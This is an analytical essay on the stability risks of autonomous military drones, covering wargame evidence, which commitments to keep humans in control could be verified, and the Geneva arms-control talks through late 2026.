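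The argument applies only partly to drones. A state whose drones could keep fighting after an attack on its communication links would have less reason to act early, just as a state with safe missile submarines does. But leaders who feel safe from nuclear attack may feel freer to take risks with conventional weapons, including autonomous ones.

### Wargames and experiments

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems, in which the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. This is the most direct experimental support for the fear of machine-speed escalation, but it comes from one game in a study that RAND calls exploratory. A game's designers also decide how quickly its machines react, so the result suggests that such escalation could happen but can't be used to estimate how often it would.

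RAND's players also changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve. This can make a threat more credible if a rival believes the change has happened, because a machine will carry it out when a person might reconsider.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a nuclear threat is more credible or effective if a machine would carry it out. They surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the public, who read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO countries that helped it. All three studies produced some evidence that automation strengthened the threat, but the results were inconsistent. The public, but not the members of parliament, also thought that automated threats were more likely to end in accidental nuclear use. A government might therefore switch on autonomy in a crisis to frighten its rival, without expecting any military gain. In Leys's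 Korean scenario, autonomous weapons replace American troops on the border with North Korea. To make the American commitment believable, programmers could set the weapons to cut contact with commanders and attack once enough North Korean soldiers crossed. A glitch or a large exercise could then start a war.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomized experiment from 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They led a fictional state whose nuclear-armed rival followed a script, moving from a territorial dispute to limited missile strikes and then to large conventional attacks. Some players received an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its military and government, and the others learned only that it had such systems. Both groups saw about the same risk of nuclear escalation, but after the large attacks, players without the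 estimate chose a stronger conventional response. Some players feared that cutting the rival's communications would leave its software working from outdated information and giving its leaders worse advice.

The stronger response suggests that uncertainty about an enemy's software can be dangerous, which matters for built-in autonomy because an enemy cannot see whether it has been switched on. But the result is fragile. CSIS compared the groups in about six ways, and six independent comparisons would have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant difference by luck, even if there were no real differences. The findings of no difference are equally fragile, because with about 15 players in each group, the study would probably have missed all but a very large effect. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, including more from outside the United States.

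The wargame closest to an actual decision to switch on autonomy is the Stanford-led *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), which put 214 experts into 48 teams advising an American president. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are crowding an aircraft carrier group near Taiwan, and the crews cannot keep up. A new AI defence system can fire by itself or wait for a person, and is 25 to 30% more effective when it fires by itself. Some teams were told that the system judged threats correctly 70 to 85% of the time, others 95 to 99%. The crews' training also varied. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the teams' recommendations.

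If that result is right, it undermines one of the main hopes for restraint, that officials will hold back while the software is unreliable. But each comparison had only about 24 teams on each side, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. In the second half of the game, the system fired on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen, regardless of what the team had advised. The teams' responses then depended on whether China used the deaths to tighten its grip on Taiwan or called for calm. This fits the view that a machine's mistake need not lead to war if both governments want to avoid one.

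Other researchers have had language models play the leaders, with conflicting results. These studies are more relevant to AI as an adviser than to AI in weapons. In a simulated Taiwan crisis described in NSI's *Artificial Instinct*, people kept escalating while the AI played defensively. Lamparth and his colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an old model, was more willing than its successors to let the weapon fire by itself. League and Dawson (2026) expected AI players to escalate a border dispute between two nuclear powers, but the players avoided war in the first game. They conclude in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody knows what causes AI players to escalate.

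None of these experiments varied whether players believed an enemy would switch on autonomy once it lost its links, and the argument depends on that belief. A wargame could vary it by letting every team cut the enemy's links during a crisis and telling only half of them that the enemy's drones can fight without an operator. If the teams that were told attacked the links less often, that would support the argument that latent autonomy is stabilizing. If they switched on their own autonomy before attacking, that would support the fear that one side's latent autonomy leads the other to switch on its own.

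## Which commitments could hold once war begins

In a crisis, a government may want to convince its rival that its drones will still need an operator's approval to attack once war begins. It can promise this in a speech, a law or a treaty. The rival will wonder whether the government would keep that promise on the first day of war, when jamming and losses give it the strongest reason to break it.

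### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to make their statements believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to face a penalty later if they go back on their word, for instance by speaking in public so that voters and allies will notice a retreat. They can also sink costs, which means bearing them at once whatever happens afterwards, as when a government spends heavily on troops near a threatened border. In Fearon's model, which dealt with threats to fight, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, though this also made war more likely because they found it harder to back down.

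A leader who promises restraint can tie hands only if others would notice a breach. Let *G* be what a state gains by breaking its promise and *F* the price it pays if others conclude that it has done so. Let *d* be the chance that they reach this conclusion when it is true, and *f* the chance that they reach it when it is false. A state that breaks its promise expects to pay *d* × *F*. One that keeps it still expects to pay *f* × *F*, because others may blame it anyway. Keeping the promise therefore pays only when

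(*d* − *f*) × *F* > *G*

The strong indicator in the earlier example caught 95% of switches and gave false alarms 5% of the time, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain from switching would be enough to deter it. The weak indicator caught 60% and gave false alarms 30% of the time, so the penalty would have to be more than three times the gain. If nobody can tell a drone that picked its own target from one whose pilot picked it, the detection rate *d* equals the false alarm rate *f*, and no penalty can deter switching.

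War makes it harder for the penalty for breaking a commitment to outweigh the gain. Switching on autonomy becomes more useful as communication links to the weapons fail, and a government that fears defeat cares less about the penalty. Voters may not punish their leaders at all if they hear that the enemy has already switched on autonomy in its own weapons.

A state can make a threat believable by spending money it can't get back, because a state that cares a great deal about a border will spend more to be believed than one that cares little. This may not work for a promise about a secret setting, such as whether a weapon's autonomy is switched on, because a state that plans to cheat may gain the most from being believed. Suppose trust is worth 2 to an honest state, because its rival holds back, and 3 to a cheater, which also gets a head start against an unprepared enemy. Both would spend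 1 to be trusted, but only the cheater would spend 2.5. No amount of spending would single out the honest state, unless it also valued trust for other reasons, such as trade.

Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that rivals come to trust each other through steps that a hostile state would find too risky to take. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that six Soviet tank divisions would leave Eastern Europe. A surprise attack would have needed those forces, and he could not have brought them back quickly. A state that turns off an autonomous mode can turn it on again in minutes, so it gives up nothing comparable.

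### What inspectors would learn

Inspection could make breaches easier to detect and false accusations rarer. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states seldom accept enough of it. Inspectors must see enough of a state's forces to confirm that it is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack those forces. If the rival needs to see more than the state can safely show, the two cannot agree, even though both would save money by arming less.

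After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors looking for hidden weapons in Iraq needed access to sites belonging to the units that protected Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence used the inspections to learn about those units. Agreement is sometimes easier to reach on nuclear missiles. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

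Targeting software leaves very little room for inspections that are both safe and useful. Inspectors would have to read the code that determines what a drone attacks, how certain the recognition must be, and what happens when the link fails. An enemy who learned this could fool every drone running the software, and the state could still change the code after the inspectors left. Coe and Vaynman wrote about building weapons rather than changing their settings, but their argument seems to apply even more strongly to settings. States would probably resist such inspections. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the Geneva talks on September 4, 2026, Turkey's delegate put on record that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

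### The commitments compared

Most of the commitments that governments and researchers have proposed address the fear that an adversary will switch on autonomy first. None would stop jamming, and only limits on area and duration set in advance help with speed.

| Commitment | Pressure it meets | Gain from breaking it on the first day | Would the enemy find out? | Cost to a state that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
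| Ban on use | Fear, if the enemy believes it | Large under heavy jamming | After days or weeks, if at all | Attacks lost whenever links fail |
| Pledge not to switch first | Fear | Small on a slow front, large between fleets | After days or weeks, if at all | The head start |
| Capability left out of the hardware | Fear of a sudden switch | None until new parts arrive | Yes, from captured drones | Often terminal guidance too |
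| No autonomous attacks on people | None directly | Small at first, larger in infantry fighting | Seldom, unless investigators can read the code | A way to stop soldiers on foot |
| No attacks on nuclear forces | Fear of escalation | Small, unless the aim is to disarm the enemy | At once | Some valuable targets |
| Limits on area and duration | Speed | Moderate | Only if the limits are public | Targets outside the limits, and commanders' time |
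| Sealed records of human control | Fear, after the event | The same as breaking the rule they support | If investigators can check enough attacks | Some secrets, when investigators open a record |
| Incident agreement | Fear before a war | Almost none | Usually at once | Less freedom to harass the other side |

A complete ban on using autonomy is hardest to keep when jamming is worst, because breaking it could more than double each drone's value, as in the earlier jamming example.

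A state gives up less by pledging not to switch on autonomy first than by pledging never to do so, because it can keep its software ready and respond in kind. On a slow front, the pledge commits states to little more than they would probably do anyway. Between two fleets, where a head start might decide the battle, few admirals would trust it. Nuclear powers have had a similar problem. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, NATO never relied on the promise, and Russia dropped it in 1993.

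Leaving the capability out of the hardware is the only commitment in the table that cannot be broken within minutes. For cheap drones it probably sacrifices too much, because the small computer that would let a drone search for targets also provides the terminal guidance that gets it through jamming. Designers could keep the computer and add an interlock, a circuit that arms the charge only after a coded signal from the operator. American nuclear weapons have had code-operated locks since the 1960s. An interlock on a radio-controlled drone would have to accept the signal before the final dive, and an engineer could remove the interlock if it were a simple part. A force that uses mostly cable-guided drones would give up very little by adding one.

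A hardware limit is also dangerous for a state that keeps it while its enemy cheats, because the enemy gets a head start of weeks instead of minutes. In the switching game, states had the strongest reason to go first when the head start was long. States would therefore need more confidence in each other to accept a hardware limit than to accept a pledge not to switch first.

### Limits on targets, areas and time

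The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target description represents people. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that such weapons would nearly always risk striking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Software is bad at telling these people from lawful targets, so an army would lose little by accepting the rule today. It would lose more on a front where the enemy attacks in small groups on foot, as Russia often does in Ukraine. Violations would also be hard to prove, because a soldier's body does not show whether a person or software selected the target. Investigators may find people listed as targets in a weapon's code, as Ukrainian experts found target types in the Zaporizhzhia wreck, but not if the code is encrypted.

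A ban on attacking nuclear forces is easier to check if it covers every attack, whether a person or software chose the target. Russia would know within minutes that someone had hit an early-warning radar, and would not need to find out whether software had picked it. India and Pakistan made a narrower agreement of this kind in 1988, when they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, despite the Kargil war of 1999 and the missile strikes of May 2025, and neither is known to have attacked a listed site. But the lists cover fixed installations, and a state would not tell its rival where its mobile launchers were. Such a ban can also rule out valuable attacks, such as Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid that hit Russian bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons.

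GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by the group of government experts discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, has states limit the types of targets and the duration, area and number of attacks. Like the advance approvals described earlier, such limits spare a commander from judging each target, but an enemy can check them only if it knows what they are. A state could announce zones at sea, as Britain did around the Falkland Islands in 1982. When British forces sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* that May, everyone could see that they had done so outside the zone. The public boundary did not prevent the attack, and Britain had warned beforehand that it might act against threats elsewhere. On land, announcing a zone would tell the enemy where to put its decoys.

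### Sealed records of human control

Altmann and Sauer's suggestion of keeping records for investigators builds on a scheme in Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For each attack, the control station would store the video the operator saw, the operator's command and the time. A program would then compute a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file at all. Nobody can rebuild the video from the hash. The state would keep the file and soon afterwards send the hash to an international body. If someone later complained about the attack, investigators could request the file and check whether its hash matched the one the state had sent.

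Jamming would not stop the ground station from recording the operator's command, because the command is sent from there. If a pilot marks a tank before the link fails, the record shows when the pilot did so. If a drone finds a tank by itself, there is no genuine command to record.

A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the file after the state submitted the hash. A program could have issued the command, or a soldier could have approved every target without looking. The scheme also doesn't reveal attacks that the state never recorded, so investigators need their own list of attacks, from wrecks or witnesses. Even honest armies will lose some files. Suppose they lose 5%, and investigators request the records of 200 attacks. They should expect about 10 gaps from an honest state and about 29 from one that let software choose the targets in a tenth of its attacks and has no records for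 those. That difference is too large to be explained by chance. With 20 attacks, the expected gaps would be about one and three, which would prove little.

Sealed records also ease Coe and Vaynman's problem, because opening one reveals the cameras and methods used in a single attack, not those of the whole force. A government at war would still be very unlikely to show a record to its enemy, and refusing would not prove guilt. It might show one to an ally, as British and American investigators shared evidence after the 2003 Tornado shootdown, or to a neutral commission after the war. Sealed records would therefore do little to calm a rival in the first week, but they might matter more to an officer who expects to answer for an attack later.

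### Incident agreements

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. An American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed in 1968 after flying low past an American carrier. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of one another and banned them from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at each other. Each side had to give several days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas, and the two navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common.

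The agreement regulated conduct that each navy could see from its own ships. It did not limit the number of ships or their weapons, so neither navy had to admit inspectors. CNAS proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in the paper that described the worry about hyperwar. Such an agreement might set minimum distances between drones and crewed ships, establish a signal that marks a craft as uncrewed, and commit each side to report malfunctions over a hotline.

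A minimum distance of 10 km between swarms would give an operator a chance to recognise a mistake before software fired. Two swarms flying towards each other at the speed of a Shahed close a 10 km gap in about 97 seconds, and a 1 km gap in under 10.

Once war has begun, a state gains almost nothing by breaking an agreement to keep swarms away from the other side's fleet, because the agreement has already served its purpose. Breaking it the day before, by sending a swarm close to that fleet, would give away some of the surprise. But states may break rules even when violations are easy to see. China and the United States both accepted a code for unplanned encounters at sea in 2014, and in 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur*.

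### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where all 128 member states have to agree before anything passes. By August 2026, more than 70 countries had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. On September 4, the expert group adopted a report containing elements of a possible agreement.

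States weakened the report in the last week of talks. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The Red Cross had already objected that the July draft contained no ban on targeting people. It also regretted the loss of a rule restricting these weapons to things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. That rule would have excluded buses, since a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a drone finds it.

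According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report's definition covers any combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and lethally engaging a target without an operator's intervention. The chair put on record that a system's capability counts, not its intended purpose. A drone with a dormant autonomous mode therefore seems to fall under the definition even while people still choose its targets, although the report leaves some room to exclude weapons sent against a particular formation that people have picked. The American directive, by contrast, relies heavily on what users intend. EJIL: Talk! adds that in a network where any sensor might pass targets to any weapon, people cannot always tell in advance which combination forms the weapon.

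Neither the December draft nor states' November decisions contain a rule on people who change a weapon's mode during a war. The December draft comes closest in two places. Under one clause, a system must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, but a commander who turns on the autonomous mode is that intervention. Under another, states are to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets. It is unclear whether changing a setting counts as a modification, and even if it does, the state would do the review itself and need not tell anyone.

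In the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, support for negotiations is broad. On October 29 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the Geneva group to start negotiating. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in 2023. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the United States and Russia both prefer voluntary guidelines.

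The Geneva convention's review conference ran from November 16 into the early hours of Saturday, November 21. A majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two that morning the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which means either Russia or the United States can still block the result. They did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The work should take two years, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

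Voluntary declarations have not filled the gap. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed an American-led declaration, but China and Russia did not join. A separate series of summits on military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where both the United States and China supported a call to action. About 60 countries endorsed the next summit's document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China both declined. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not cover conventional drones.

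### Whether to ban what nobody can verify

After the November conference, Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urged states to take the issue to another forum. Governments negotiated the landmine and cluster munitions treaties outside the Geneva convention, among states that were willing to sign. A ban on autonomous weapons made this way could be strict, but the United States, Russia and Israel probably would not join.

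Supporters of a ban can point out that much of the law of war has no inspectors. Soldiers may not kill prisoners or fake a surrender, and armies enforce these rules through training, discipline and trials. A ban could work the same way by changing what armies buy and practise in peacetime, so that an army that switched to autonomy in wartime would be as unprepared as the American submarine crews of 1941. It would also give engineers, suppliers and allies a clear reason to refuse, and it might limit the spread of these weapons to armed groups. In 1995 states adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons against lasers designed to blind people. The protocol has no inspections, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely since. Armies had other ways to stop soldiers, though, so they gave up little by accepting it.

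Opponents of a ban can point to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which also lacks inspections. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, while the Soviet Union signed and then secretly built an enormous programme with tens of thousands of staff. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Moscow blamed tainted meat for over a decade. A software setting is much easier to conceal than a germ factory. Cheating would be harder for a democracy with courts, journalists and a parliament than for a dictatorship, so the ban might mainly bind the states that least need it. Complying would also bring such a state little reassurance, because its rival could not see that it was doing so.

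The Soviet case weakens the argument for a ban less than it seems to, because Soviet cheating never gave Moscow an advantage in a war. An honest state risks less under a ban on use alone, because on a slow front it could soon respond to a violation by switching on software it already had. But such a ban leaves every signatory's drones ready to switch to autonomy. A ban on possession would take that option away from the states that obeyed it, leaving them most exposed to any that did not.
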